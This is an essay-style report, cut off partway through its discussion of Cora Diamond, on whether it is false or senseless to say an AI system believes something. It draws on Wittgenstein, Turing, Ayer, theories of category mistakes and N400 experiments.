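# Is it false or senseless to say that an AI system believes or knows something?

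## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers, journalists and ordinary users say that AI systems believe things, know things and think about them. Some philosophers hold that many of these sentences are true. Others hold that they are false, because no present system meets the requirements for belief or knowledge. A third position is that the sentences are senseless, and so neither true nor false, like the sentence "The number two is green." Ludwig Wittgenstein came close to this position in the 1930s, and Alan Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think in similar words in 1950. The position survives in the complaint that attributing beliefs to a machine is a category error, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as the default skeptical view.

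The word causes trouble in working research too. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a January 2026 post by Jessica Hullman on a Columbia University statistics blog, recounts a dialogue she "overheard (more or less)". A speaker was presenting a study in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, made a series of medical decisions. The plan was to use the models' decisions and reported beliefs to infer a utility function, a scoring of outcomes that would make sense of the decisions. A listener interrupted at the word "beliefs". The speaker offered "subjective distributions" instead, and the listener replied that "subjective" implies a person who experiences something. "Belief-like representation" and "risk representations" were not accepted either, and the moderator closed the session before the two had agreed on a term.

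The dialogue is partly satire, but in the comments Hullman explains the real difficulty behind it. Decision theorists conventionally call the probabilities they elicit from an agent a "belief distribution", and she had never seen anyone object to the term when the agent was an idealized rational one. One reader replied that "belief" implies a sort of consciousness that computers lack.

The objections in the seminar were of different kinds. A listener who finds it unclear whether language models have beliefs like people do has a doubt that more evidence might settle. But someone who protests that models are "just patterns of activation" may be making a stronger claim, that a pattern is the wrong sort of thing to believe anything. No result the speaker could have presented would have answered that claim.

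### False and senseless

In this report, an attribution is a sentence that credits something with believing, knowing or thinking, such as "the assistant believes that Lyon is in France". The words after "that" express a proposition, which is something a person can assert or suppose and that can be true or false. A French speaker who says "Lyon est en France" expresses the same proposition. A truth-value is either true or false, and this proposition's is true. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, correctly or not. Knowing it also requires that it be true, and a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. The dispute is about the whole attribution rather than the proposition about Lyon, and includes whether the attribution has a truth-value at all.

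If the attribution "the assistant believes that Lyon is in France" is false, then its negation, "the assistant does not believe that Lyon is in France", is true, and anyone who asserts the negation tells us something about the assistant. If the attribution is senseless, meaning that it expresses nothing that could be true or false, then its negation is senseless too, because adding "not" to words that express nothing does not make them express something. The same applies to "machines have no beliefs". If attributions of belief to machines are senseless, this sentence does not report a discovery, as "whales have no gills" does, because there was never a possibility for anyone to investigate and rule out.

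The British philosopher A. J. Ayer drew this consequence for religion in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). On Ayer's view, according to Law (2022) in *Ayer on Religious Language*, someone who says "God exists" fails to assert anything, even something false. Ayer wrote that if "there is a god" is nonsensical then so is the atheist's claim that "there is no god", "since it is only a significant proposition that can be significantly contradicted". His view also rules out agnosticism, which treats the existence of a god as an open possibility. Ayer called these sentences nonsensical because no observation could bear on them. Few philosophers now accept that test of meaning, but the point about negation does not depend on it.

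If it is senseless to say that an AI system has beliefs, it is also senseless to say that it has none. Someone who says that next year's models may have beliefs, or that it is too early to tell, is in the agnostic's position and has also said nothing. Even "the assistant knows that Lyon is in Spain", which seems false whatever one thinks of machines, would not be false. Many people who call talk of machine belief nonsense also want to insist that machines have no beliefs, and on the face of it they cannot hold both views. They can still say "Nobody who utters that attribution says anything true", which is a claim about a sentence and may well be correct. Some philosophers also deny that negating a senseless sentence produces another senseless one, and find it plainly true that the number two is not green. Theories of category mistakes disagree about this.

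Two other uses of "nonsense" and "senseless" can mislead. In everyday life people cry "Nonsense!" at a remark that is obviously false or crazy, a use mentioned in *Nonsense and the New Wittgenstein*, a Cardiff University thesis. A remark has to say something to be false, so this use doesn't show that the remark is senseless in the philosopher's meaning. Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) separates the senseless from the nonsensical. "Either it is raining or it is not" is a tautology, which is true in any weather and so gives no information about the weather. Wittgenstein calls tautologies senseless but not nonsensical, and von Wright, in *Remarks on Wittgenstein's use of the terms “Sinn”, “sinnlos”, “unsinnig” …*, thinks it right to infer that contradictions are senseless too. This report uses the two words to mean the same thing and applies neither to tautologies, since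 they are true.

### Wittgenstein's coloured number and Turing's poll

The comparison between a thinking machine and a coloured number comes from the Blue Book, notes that Wittgenstein dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, quoted here from the Wittgenstein Project's text. He asks whether a machine could think after describing a temptation to picture two worlds built of different materials, one mental and one physical, and a view that mental phenomena emerge once an animal body has become complex enough. The trouble, he writes, is that "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. He distinguishes this from the trouble of not yet knowing a machine that could do the job, which is what someone would have faced a hundred years earlier when asking whether a machine could liquefy a gas. He adds in brackets that someone who took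 the question about the number seriously might ask what colour it could be, since it has none of the colours known to us.

The two comparisons differ in whether further investigation could answer the question. Someone who wonders whether gases can be liquefied knows roughly what success would look like and can leave the rest to engineers. But inspecting the number 3 more closely would not help anyone find its colour, because a person who looks for one has misunderstood the words.

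It is unclear how firmly Wittgenstein holds that it is nonsense to say a machine thinks. Earlier in the Blue Book he says that the impossibility of a machine having toothache "is a logical one". But he writes only that the sentence about thinking "seems" nonsensical, and soon afterwards he discusses trouble caused by our own way of expression. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, set out two readings. On the plainer one, he holds that whether a machine can think is a conceptual question, not a scientific one. On the other, he notices in himself an urge to call the thinking machine absurd and wants to know where the urge comes from. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes him to be alleging a category mistake at this stage and finds his later remarks more ambivalent. Penco also points out that the Blue Book describes thinking as "the activity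 of operating with signs", a description that seems to fit computers too. The passage is good evidence that the sentence strikes a careful listener as nonsense, but it is a weak argument that the sentence is nonsense.

Turing had attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, begins with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it almost at once. He argues that if common usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", one would have to look for the answer in a Gallup poll, which is absurd. He replaces the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing calls the original question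 "too meaningless to deserve discussion" only later, after describing digital computers, and predicts that the use of the words will change.

Turing seems to have called the question "too meaningless" because its words were too loose for the argument to be worth having. People sometimes cite the phrase as evidence that he thought the question was senseless, but that is doubtful. "Too meaningless" allows for degrees, whereas a sentence, as the contrast stands so far, either has a truth-value or lacks one. He also goes on to answer, one by one, people who hold that machines cannot think, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought their claim was senseless.

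Livengood and Sytsma ran something like the poll. When asked whether a machine could think, 17 of 65 people said yes (26 percent). For "computer" it was 27 of 75 (36 percent) and for "robot" 27 of 56 (48 percent), although nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines and everyone agreed that robots are. Only the gap between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. The answers depend to some degree on the noun, which supports part of Turing's distrust. They do not show that people find the question meaningful, because the form offered only "Yes" and "No", so respondents who thought it senseless could not say so.

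### What is supposed to do the believing

Wittgenstein and Turing wrote about machines in general, but most of the attributions now in dispute concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, given the ones before it. This pretraining, often on trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on sample exchanges, and on answers that people have ranked, turns it into an assistant. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers connect models to search engines, databases and other software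 so that they can carry out long tasks. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or passed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming.

A person who says that the assistant believes that Lyon is in France may be talking about the trained network, the deployed system with its tools, or the character that the system presents to the user. What is true of one may not be true of the others. The network alone has no basis for saying when tomorrow's first train leaves Lyon for Paris, but a system with access to the timetable can give the right answer. If a user tells the assistant to play a sailor who is convinced that Lyon lies on the coast, the sailor will talk about the harbour at Lyon, but the network's weights will not have changed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to test for this gap by distinguishing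 a model that merely plays a role from one that has adopted the role's beliefs as its own.

Whether it is senseless to say that an AI system believes something depends partly on what "AI system" refers to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) define the model as the abstract function that an architecture and a set of weights specify. They report the philosopher David Chalmers's reasons for denying that this is what we talk to: an abstract function need not exist anywhere in the world, does not change during a conversation, and yields wildly different behaviour from one context to the next. If it is senseless to say that a number has a colour, it may also be senseless to say that a function, which is similarly abstract, has a belief. It would not follow that it is senseless to say this of the running system, which is a concrete thing that receives messages and sends replies.

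The deployed system is also hard to pin down, because successive turns of one conversation may run on hardware in New York, Texas and California, while a single processor handles many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore give more weight to the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers an entity bound to the thread of a conversation, which can survive a switch from one model to another. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" rather than beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects one step of the computation to the next for there to be any lasting conversational partner. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network's attention mechanism carries forward far more from earlier in the conversation than the transcript preserves. They also note that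 even someone who regards attributions as a useful fiction has to decide which entity the fiction is about.

### Two neighbouring questions

Whether it makes sense to say that an AI system has beliefs is a separate question from whether the system's output means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the output means nothing, because words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models have none. When a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out the same sentence asserts nothing. Readers of a model's output supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words,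 and they often learn something true by doing so.

Their argument works only if attributions of belief and intention to machines make sense, even though its conclusion sounds like support for the view that they are senseless. One of their two premises is that language models lack the intentions and beliefs that meaning requires. For that premise to be true, "the model intends to refer to the animal" has to be false, and a sentence has to be meaningful to be false. If such attributions were senseless, the premise would be senseless too and could not support the conclusion.

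Whether an AI system believes anything can be separated from whether it is conscious, though the reader who told Hullman that "belief" implies consciousness joined the two questions. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but did not think it had to be solved before his own question could be answered. A philosopher may hold that only conscious beings believe anything. If it is also true that no AI system is conscious, every attribution of belief to an AI system would be false, and "the assistant has no beliefs" would be true. To conclude from this view that such attributions are senseless, one would have to show that "the assistant is conscious" is senseless too.

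## How theories of category mistakes explain the oddness

A sentence can sound odd without being senseless. The similarity between "The assistant believes that Lyon is in France" and "The number two is green" therefore proves little until someone explains what is wrong with the sentence about the number. Philosophers call sentences like that one category mistakes. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave them this name in 1949, though he had been writing about them since the 1930s, partly under Bertrand Russell's influence.

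Russell wanted to get rid of a paradox about sets. Most sets are not members of themselves. The set of all spoons, for example, is not a spoon. But the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if, and only if, it is not. To avoid this paradox, Russell sorted things into types and let "is a member of *s*" apply meaningfully only to things of a type that excludes *s*. "*s* is a member of *s*" is then meaningless, so nobody can state the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, a survey by the Oxford philosopher Ofra Magidor that she revised in January 2025, Ryle thought the method would work far beyond set theory. If a philosophical puzzle rested on a confusion of types, he thought, exposing the confusion would remove the puzzle.

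Ryle (1938), in *Categories*, asked what could fill the gap in a sentence such as "… is in bed". Grammar requires only a noun or something that works like one, so "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical but absurd. Ryle concluded that the filler must also be of the right logical type. The test seems to produce too many types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*, J. J. C. Smart objected in 1953 that it would put chairs and tables in different categories, because it makes sense to call the seat of a chair hard but not, he claimed, the seat of a table.

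In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that it is a category mistake to treat the mind as a further thing besides the body. He compared people who do this to a visitor at a cricket match who has watched the bowlers, batsmen and fielders and asks which player supplies the team spirit. It is unclear how similar this mistake is to the one in "Saturday is in bed". Ryle's argument also doesn't directly support the claim that machines cannot be said to believe things, because it concerns a mistake that people make about other people.

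By the 1950s most philosophers who discussed category mistakes thought they were meaningless. Arthur Prior, who thought they were merely false, complained in 1954 that people with his view "must nowadays count themselves among the heretics". W. V. O. Quine also thought they were false, and attributed the majority view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Neither said much about why a category mistake, if merely false, should sound so much worse than an ordinary falsehood like "Paris is in Spain". Later theories try to explain this, and only some of them imply that a category mistake is neither true nor false.

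### One sentence, two authors

Suppose that Nina asks a railway company about a trip and gets a reply that lists Lyon among the cities of France. She tells a colleague, "Whoever wrote this reply believes that Lyon is in France." If an employee wrote the reply, her remark is ordinary and very probably true. But if a language model produced it, and attributions of belief to machines are category mistakes, she has made one without noticing. The tests below come from the literature on category mistakes, but their application to Nina's sentence is not a published result. Readers can check the judgements by considering whether the sentences sound odd to them.

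Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his theory, a speaker's mental dictionary marks "boy" as animate and "sincerity" as abstract, and marks "admire" as needing an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" is ungrammatical, unlike "The boy admires sincerity." His best argument was that grammar needs such marks anyway, since we say "the boy who" and "the book which" but not "the boy which" or "the book who." But the theory also needs marks that no other rule of grammar uses, such as one for grapes. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and it is a category mistake to use the first for picking dates or the second for putting on gloves.

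Nina's sentence raises a more basic difficulty, because its grammar cannot depend on what happened in the railway company's office. The usual example in the literature is "The thing I am thinking about is green", which is fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen and odd if it is the number two. The words and their arrangement are the same in both cases, so any fault in the grammar would be too.

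The word "whoever" complicates the example a little because it suggests a person. Someone who learns that a model produced the reply may object to "whoever" or "wrote" but not to "believes". The sentence "The thing that produced this reply believes that Lyon is in France" avoids this problem. The wording would be rude if an employee had produced the reply, but the same tests apply to it.

### Are category mistakes meaningless?

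Most linguists still seem to hold that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. This view fits nearly everyone's first reaction to them. It could also provide a simple definition of category mistakes, since there may be no other sentences that are both grammatical and meaningless. Defenders of the view usually assume that "two" and "green" keep their ordinary meanings in "Two is green" and that these meanings clash. The American philosopher Cora Diamond rejects this assumption.

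The argument from context works against this view too. The meaning of a sentence, in the sense that matters here, is what it shares with its translations. A translator could put Nina's sentence into French without knowing whether an employee or a model wrote the railway company's reply. So if her words have a meaning when an employee wrote it, they have the same meaning when a model did.

A second argument starts from reports of what people say. "John said that two is green" is a good sentence and may be true, whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is not a sentence. If a report gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts, and "two is green" is one of those parts, then "two is green" has a meaning. Someone who holds that it is meaningless can reply that the clause after "that" is not part of the report in this way, as Donald Davidson's theory of reports implies, but this reply depends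 on a disputed theory. Nina's colleague can likewise report that Nina said that whoever wrote the reply believes that Lyon is in France, and this report is true whatever produced the reply.

Magidor (2009), in *Category mistakes are meaningful*, also argues from compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning is composed of the meanings of its parts. The principle alone does not show that every grammatical combination of meaningful words has a meaning. But a defender of the meaninglessness view needs rules that give meanings to acceptable sentences, and the obvious rules also give meanings to category mistakes. If "two" stands for a number, "Desky" for a certain desk, and "is green" and "is prime" for functions that take an object and return a truth-value, then a rule that handles "Desky is green" and "Two is prime" also handles "Two is green". Similarly, a rule that covers "The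 employee believes that Lyon is in France" and "The model runs on a server in Texas" also covers "The model believes that Lyon is in France". Anyone who holds that this last sentence is meaningless has to add a restriction and justify it.

The argument from metaphor is less direct. A critic may call a poem pregnant, meaning that it is rich in ideas. On the account of metaphor that goes back to Paul Grice, listeners notice that the literal content would be absurd and look for something else the speaker could mean, so the sentence must have a literal content. On Josef Stern's rival account, only the word "pregnant" needs a literal meaning, which context then replaces with another. Magidor answers with a longer metaphor, about a student who has given up a thesis idea: "She dropkicked the idea noisily off the nearest cliff!" She argues that context has to work on the whole phrase after "she",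 so that phrase needs a literal meaning, and once it has one there is no reason to deny that the sentence has one too. Malik (2018), in *Metaphorical Utterances and Category Mistakes*, questions the close tie between metaphor and category mistakes that Magidor's arguments rest on. The argument from context is harder to resist because it doesn't depend on a theory of metaphor or of reports.

### Meaning without truth

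Some philosophers hold that a category mistake has a meaning but expresses no proposition. A sentence's meaning is distinct from the proposition it expresses. "I am tall" has one meaning, but it expresses one proposition when Sophie says it and another when Jim does. This view answers the argument from context, because it allows Nina's words to express a proposition if an employee typed the reply but not if a model produced it.

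One version of the view attributes the oddness to missing information. "Green" can mean different shades, or apply to different parts of a thing, and perhaps we can't tell which colour property is meant when the word is applied to the number two. But if someone says, "This pen is green. So is the number two," the first sentence settles which property both sentences are about, and the second is still odd. On another version, the words have contents, but those contents fail to combine. Suppose, however, that an employee typed the reply, so that Nina's remark expresses a proposition. We can ask whether that proposition would have been true if the company had left the reply to a model. In that imagined situation, the same proposition attributes a belief to a model. Nina's remark is not itself a category mistake, because an employee typed the reply, but the example makes it hard to maintain that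 belief and a model cannot combine in a proposition.

Another view accepts that a category mistake expresses a proposition but denies that the proposition has a truth-value. James Shaw argues for this with an example. Bob has some trees and a pile of planks in his yard. When we hear "Bob uprooted everything in his yard and burned it", we think only of the trees, but when we hear "Bob burned everything in his yard", we include the planks. Shaw explains this by saying that "Bob uprooted the plank" has no truth-value, and that listeners leave out the planks so that the whole sentence can have one. Poppy Mankowitz gives a counterexample. Xerxes untangles the cables on his desk and puts them away, but leaves the books and papers where they are. "Xerxes untangled and put away everything on his desk" is false, so listeners have not left out the books, even though it is odd to speak of untangling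 a book.

Timothy Williamson has an argument that no proposition can lack a truth-value. It uses two principles that most people accept as soon as they understand them:

- (T) It is true that *p* exactly when *p*.
- (F) It is false that *p* exactly when not *p*.

Suppose that the proposition that two is green is neither true nor false. Then two is not green, by (T), because the proposition is not true, and it is not the case that two is not green, by (F), because the proposition is not false. This is a contradiction. Anyone who thinks that Nina's sentence expresses a proposition about a model, but one without a truth-value, faces the same problem. They have to say both that the model does not believe that Lyon is in France and that it is not the case that the model does not believe this. Philosophers who hold that category mistakes express no proposition avoid the argument, because there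 is then nothing to substitute for *p*.

One can avoid this conclusion by giving up (T) or (F), as some philosophers have already done because of the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Shaw suggests that the principles appeal to us only while we think of ordinary instances, such as one about rain. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, replies that we accept the instance about rain without knowing anything about the weather, which suggests that we are responding to the nature of truth in general. Manuel García-Carpintero, who reviewed her 2013 book on category mistakes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects with the example of "this is red" when "this" picks out nothing. It seems reasonable to say that "this is red" is then neither true nor false, but that the claim that it is true is false, in which case (T) fails. Williamson's argument shows that accepting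 propositions without truth-values means giving up (T) or (F), and how serious a drawback that is depends on what one already thinks about the liar.

If "Two is green" has no truth-value, we also need a way to work out the truth-value, if any, of longer sentences that contain it. Logicians have several systems for handling such gaps. In weak Kleene logic, one gap anywhere leaves the whole sentence without a truth-value. In strong Kleene logic, the whole sentence has a truth-value whenever the other parts are enough to fix it. Supervaluation fills each gap with "true" or "false" in every possible way, and the whole sentence is true if it comes out true every time and false if it comes out false every time.

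| Sentence | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| If numbers have colours, then two is green | no value | true | true |
| Something is green | no value | true | true |
| Either two is green or five is prime | no value | true | true |
| Two is green and Lisbon is the capital of France | no value | false | false |
| Either two is green or two isn't green | no value | no value | true |

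Weak Kleene logic gives the wrong result for the second line. "Something is green" is plainly true, but if "something" covers numbers, the whole sentence lacks a truth-value because "Two is green" lacks one. By the same reasoning, "Something believes that Lyon is in France" would lack a truth-value if "something" covered language models, although millions of French people believe it. Strong Kleene logic and supervaluation avoid this result, but they give the sentences about five and Lisbon a truth-value, so a theory that explains oddness by missing truth-values cannot explain why those sentences sound odd. Only supervaluation makes the last line true, as ordinary logic does.

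### False, and pointless to say

Grice's account of conversation, which came later, can support Prior and Quine's unorthodox view that category mistakes are true or false rather than senseless. On Grice's account, we expect speakers to say what they believe and to tell us something useful. "Two is green" sounds odd because it is so obviously false that nobody could sincerely say it, while "Two isn't green" sounds odd because it is too obviously true to be worth saying. If this is right, people who find talk of machine belief absurd can still insist that machines have no beliefs without undermining their own position.

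But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way, and no one wants to call it meaningless. "Either the temperature in London is green, or it is zero degrees" sounds odd even though it is not obvious whether it is true, since that depends on the weather. The theory is even less useful for Nina's sentence, because people disagree about whether language models believe things. If her sentence is false of a model, it is not obviously false to everyone who hears it.

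### Failed presupposition

The explanation that Magidor defends attributes the oddness to presupposition, the linguists' term for what a sentence takes for granted. Presupposition is common in ordinary sentences. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking", because presuppositions survive under "not". They disappear when an "if" clause states them first, so "If Jack was murdered, then it was Jill who murdered him" does not presuppose that anyone murdered Jack.

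If "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, "Two is green" should behave like these sentences, and it does. "Two isn't green" is just as odd. "If numbers have colours, then two is green" is surprising but not odd in that way. "Two is green and Lisbon is the capital of France" is odd because a sentence joined by "and" inherits the presuppositions of its first half. García-Carpintero adds a test based on how people interrupt a speaker who has taken something for granted. One can respond to "This is green" with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that could have a colour."

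Nicholas Asher and Magidor both explain category mistakes by presupposition, but they disagree about what is presupposed and what happens when the presupposition fails. For Asher, "is green" requires a subject of a general type, such as physical object, and the meanings of the words determine whether the subject belongs to that type. If it does not, the sentence has no truth-value and perhaps no meaning. For Magidor, "is green" requires only that the subject have a colour, and the requirement is met if the people in the conversation take this for granted. If they do not, the sentence is odd but still true or false.

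Magidor's evidence is a set of short speeches. A physicist might say that photons are not concrete objects but still have colours, and that this photon, for example, is green. The audience still doesn't think that photons are concrete objects, so on Asher's theory the last claim should sound odd, but it doesn't. The same test can be applied to "believes". Suppose an engineer says, "Living things aren't the only things with beliefs. Language models have them too. This one, for example, believes that Lyon is in France." A listener may think that the engineer is wrong, but the last sentence sounds no odder than the two before it. If the meaning of "believes" required a living subject, the last sentence should still sound odd, since everybody present agrees that the model is not alive. Magidor's treatment of other verbs suggests a weaker requirement, such as being able to believe things.

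Her account also allows for degrees of oddness. She observes that "This rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" is not as bad as "This number is thinking about the theory of relativity", and attributes the difference to how easily listeners can accept, for the sake of conversation, what each sentence takes for granted. A sentence that sounds like a category mistake may also be true. Before the theory of relativity, "Space-time is curved" would probably have been a textbook example of a category mistake, even though it was already true.

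Many sentences with failed presuppositions, such as "The king of France is bald", are not category mistakes, so failed presupposition alone cannot distinguish category mistakes, and Magidor grants that it is hard to say what does. García-Carpintero accepts that presupposition explains the oddness but objects to Magidor's claim that category mistakes are false. He can think of no way to find out that "Two is green" is false, as opposed to deciding to call it false. If he is right, failed presupposition may still leave a sentence without a truth-value.

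### A peanut in love

Magidor's account implies that changing what listeners take for granted can remove the oddness. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) had already tested something close to this in Dutch, in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of students listening to short stories and examined the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word is harder to fit into its context.

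In the first experiment, 31 students heard 60 six-sentence stories mixed with 90 others, and the analysis used recordings from 24 of the students. In half of the 60 stories a woman talked to a man, and in the other half she talked to an object. In one story, for example, a psychotherapist received either a sailor or a yacht with emotional problems. In the first sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" (p = 0.024). There was no significant difference between the two words in the third and fifth sentences, where the therapist consoled and then advised the patient. The verb "consoled" still produced a small effect in the third sentence, possibly because listeners expected "yacht" to follow and had not fully accepted a yacht as a patient. That effect was gone by the fifth sentence.

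The second experiment tested whether a story could override ordinary knowledge. Another 42 students heard 60 stories in which an object behaved like a person, including one about a peanut that danced, smiled and sang about a girl he had just met. Its fifth sentence was either "The peanut was in love" or "The peanut was salted". "Salted" produced the larger N400 (F(1,41) = 27.14, p = 0.001), so within a few sentences listeners had come to find "in love" easier to understand than "salted" as a description of the peanut.

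Nieuwland and Van Berkum conclude that listeners do not first work out what a sentence means by itself and only then consult the story. This counts against a theory on which "in love" requires a living subject before context is considered. But a simpler explanation may be that the words "singing", "crazy" and "cute" made "in love" more expected. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, ran the original Dutch stories through six small language models and measured how improbable the critical word was under each model. With the whole story, all six narrowed the gap between "in love" and "salted", and two reversed it, as the students had. Two of the three sets of word vectors they tried (lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near which others) also gave the reversal. Van Berkum (2008) had argued from other experiments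 that such effects of context are not just due to associations between words, so the cause is still in dispute.

The N400 does not measure whether a sentence has a meaning or a truth-value. *Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz 2024) reviews experiments in which it rises for sentences that are merely false. Dutch readers showed it when they read that Dutch trains, which are yellow, are white. It did not rise significantly at the verb in "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam", which is a clear category mistake. Someone who thinks that "The peanut was in love" is literally meaningless can reply that the students understood it as fiction, since almost all of them said they had pictured something like a cartoon character. The study is still good evidence that context can quickly remove the feeling of oddness, which makes the feeling a poor guide to what a sentence can mean.

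### The reply again

We can test Nina's sentence for presupposition by negating it, which gives "Whoever wrote this reply does not believe that Lyon is in France". Said of an employee, this suggests that the employee is wrong about Lyon or insincere. Said of a model by someone who thinks that no model believes anything, it is misleading, because it sounds like a criticism of the model's knowledge of geography. The speaker will want to add "because it doesn't believe anything", just as one wants to add "because numbers have no colours" to "Two isn't green". But "believe" is an awkward verb for this test, because even of a person, "She doesn't believe that it will rain" usually conveys that she believes it won't. Part of the misleading suggestion may therefore come from how we ordinarily use "doesn't believe", and not from a category mistake.

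A sceptic can comfortably accept the conditional "If language models have beliefs, then whoever wrote this reply believes that Lyon is in France", and "If numbers have colours, then two is green" also lacks the usual oddness. But once we grant that models have beliefs, the reply gives us a reason to pick this belief over the belief that Lyon is in Spain, whereas granting that numbers have colours gives us no reason to pick green for two. A sceptic may answer that we choose the model's belief only by treating its reply as if a person had written it. That may be so, but we don't have even a pretence like this for choosing a number's colour.

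The two cases are alike in reports, since "Nina said that whoever wrote this reply believes that Lyon is in France" is as acceptable as "John said that two is green". They differ in what an audience will accept. Almost nobody will grant that two has a colour, except in a lecture by a philosopher defending the idea, but Nina and her colleague may well disagree about whether a model can believe things. If they do, one of them hears a category mistake where the other hears an ordinary remark.

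On Magidor's account, the colleague's discomfort does not show whether Nina's remark is true. On an account like García-Carpintero's, the remark may lack a truth-value, but only if its presupposition fails. If the presupposition is that whatever produced the reply can believe things, then showing that it fails requires showing that a language model cannot believe things. The sentence "A language model cannot believe things" would then have to be true, so it could not be senseless.

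## Cora Diamond's account of nonsense

In *What Nonsense Might Be* (1981), Cora Diamond sets out an alternative to the idea that category mistakes are meaningless because the meanings of their words clash. She thinks this idea attracts people mainly because they can see no other. She says she aims only to show that the alternative, which she finds in Wittgenstein and the German logician Gottlob Frege, is a possible view.

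Her argument compares two sentences:

- Scott kept a runcible at Abbotsford.
- Caesar is a prime number.

On what Diamond calls the natural view, "Scott kept a runcible at Abbotsford" and "Caesar is a prime number" fail for different reasons. The first is about the novelist Walter Scott and his house. Nobody has given "runcible", a nonsense word of Edward Lear's, a meaning, so the sentence in effect has a blank in it. The second comes from Rudolf Carnap's 1931 attack on metaphysics. "Caesar" and "prime number" do have meanings, but a Roman general is the wrong type of thing to be prime. *The Sense Is Where You Find It* (2022) sums up the contrast by saying that the sentence about Scott has too little meaning, as it were, and the one about Caesar too much.

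Later writers call this the substantial view of nonsense. Diamond's alternative, the austere view, is that both sentences fail because they contain a word that nobody has given a meaning in that position, and that this is the only way a sentence can be nonsense.

### From the context principle to the austere view

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege made it a rule that anyone who wants to know what a word means should look at how it occurs in a proposition and never consider it by itself. Philosophers call this the context principle. He paired it with a rule to keep logic separate from psychology, because someone who asks what "Caesar" means by itself is likely to answer with whatever comes to mind, such as a man in a laurel wreath. But a person can use the name just as well with a different picture in mind, or none.

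The same word can also have different roles in different sentences. In "Vienna is the capital of Austria", "Vienna" names a city. In Frege's example "Trieste is no Vienna", it is a description meaning something like "splendid city". Diamond contrasts "Smith has Parkinson's hat" with "Smith has Parkinson's disease". In the first, "Parkinson" identifies the owner of the hat, but in the second it is only part of a longer expression. Knowing how people have used a word before is not enough to determine its role in a particular sentence.

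According to the natural view, "Caesar" names the general in "Caesar is a prime number", just as it does in "Caesar crossed the Rubicon". But a name in a sentence contributes to what the sentence says, and defenders of the natural view agree that "Caesar is a prime number" says nothing, so the name has nothing to contribute to. The same is true of "prime number". Bogucki (2023), in *A defence of the austere view of nonsense*, explains this with Wittgenstein's distinction between a sign, which is a mark or sound, and a symbol, which is a sign in meaningful use. "Caesar is a prime number" and "5 is a prime number" have signs in common but no symbols.

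Diamond accepts that English has rules for these words, but she thinks the rules apply conditionally. If "Venus is more massive than Mercury" expresses a thought about two planets, then "Venus" there names a planet and not a goddess, "Mercury" names a planet and not a metal, and the rules determine what the sentence means. But we cannot tell from the rules alone that the words are used this way on a given occasion.

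Diamond has another argument, which depends less on Frege. In notes he dictated to G. E. Moore in 1914, Wittgenstein remarked that an illogical language would be one in which you could put an event into a hole. Diamond illustrates this with a sentence that places the execution of Charles I in the crater of Vesuvius. Someone who calls the sentence nonsense because an event cannot be in a crater seems to understand what it says and to reject that. But if it says that an event is in a crater, it is false, not nonsense. Wittgenstein later warned against the idea of a sentence whose sense is senseless.

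Peter Hacker, a leading defender of the substantial view, replies that there is nothing illogical about putting a word where a rule forbids it. On his account, a sentence can be nonsense without expressing an impossible thought, because it is enough that the rules exclude the combination of words. This avoids the incoherence but brings him closer to Diamond, because the language gives no sense to a combination that its rules exclude. They still disagree about whether the words in such a combination keep their meanings.

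### Giving the sentence a sense

If the meanings of its words are not what makes the sentence about Caesar fail, they do not prevent anyone from using it to say something. If a mathematician discovered a very large prime and named it "Caesar", the sentence "Caesar is a prime number" would be true. Or suppose historians started to call a ruler who shares power with nobody a "prime number", because a prime has no divisors except itself and one. The sentence would then arguably be true of the dictator.

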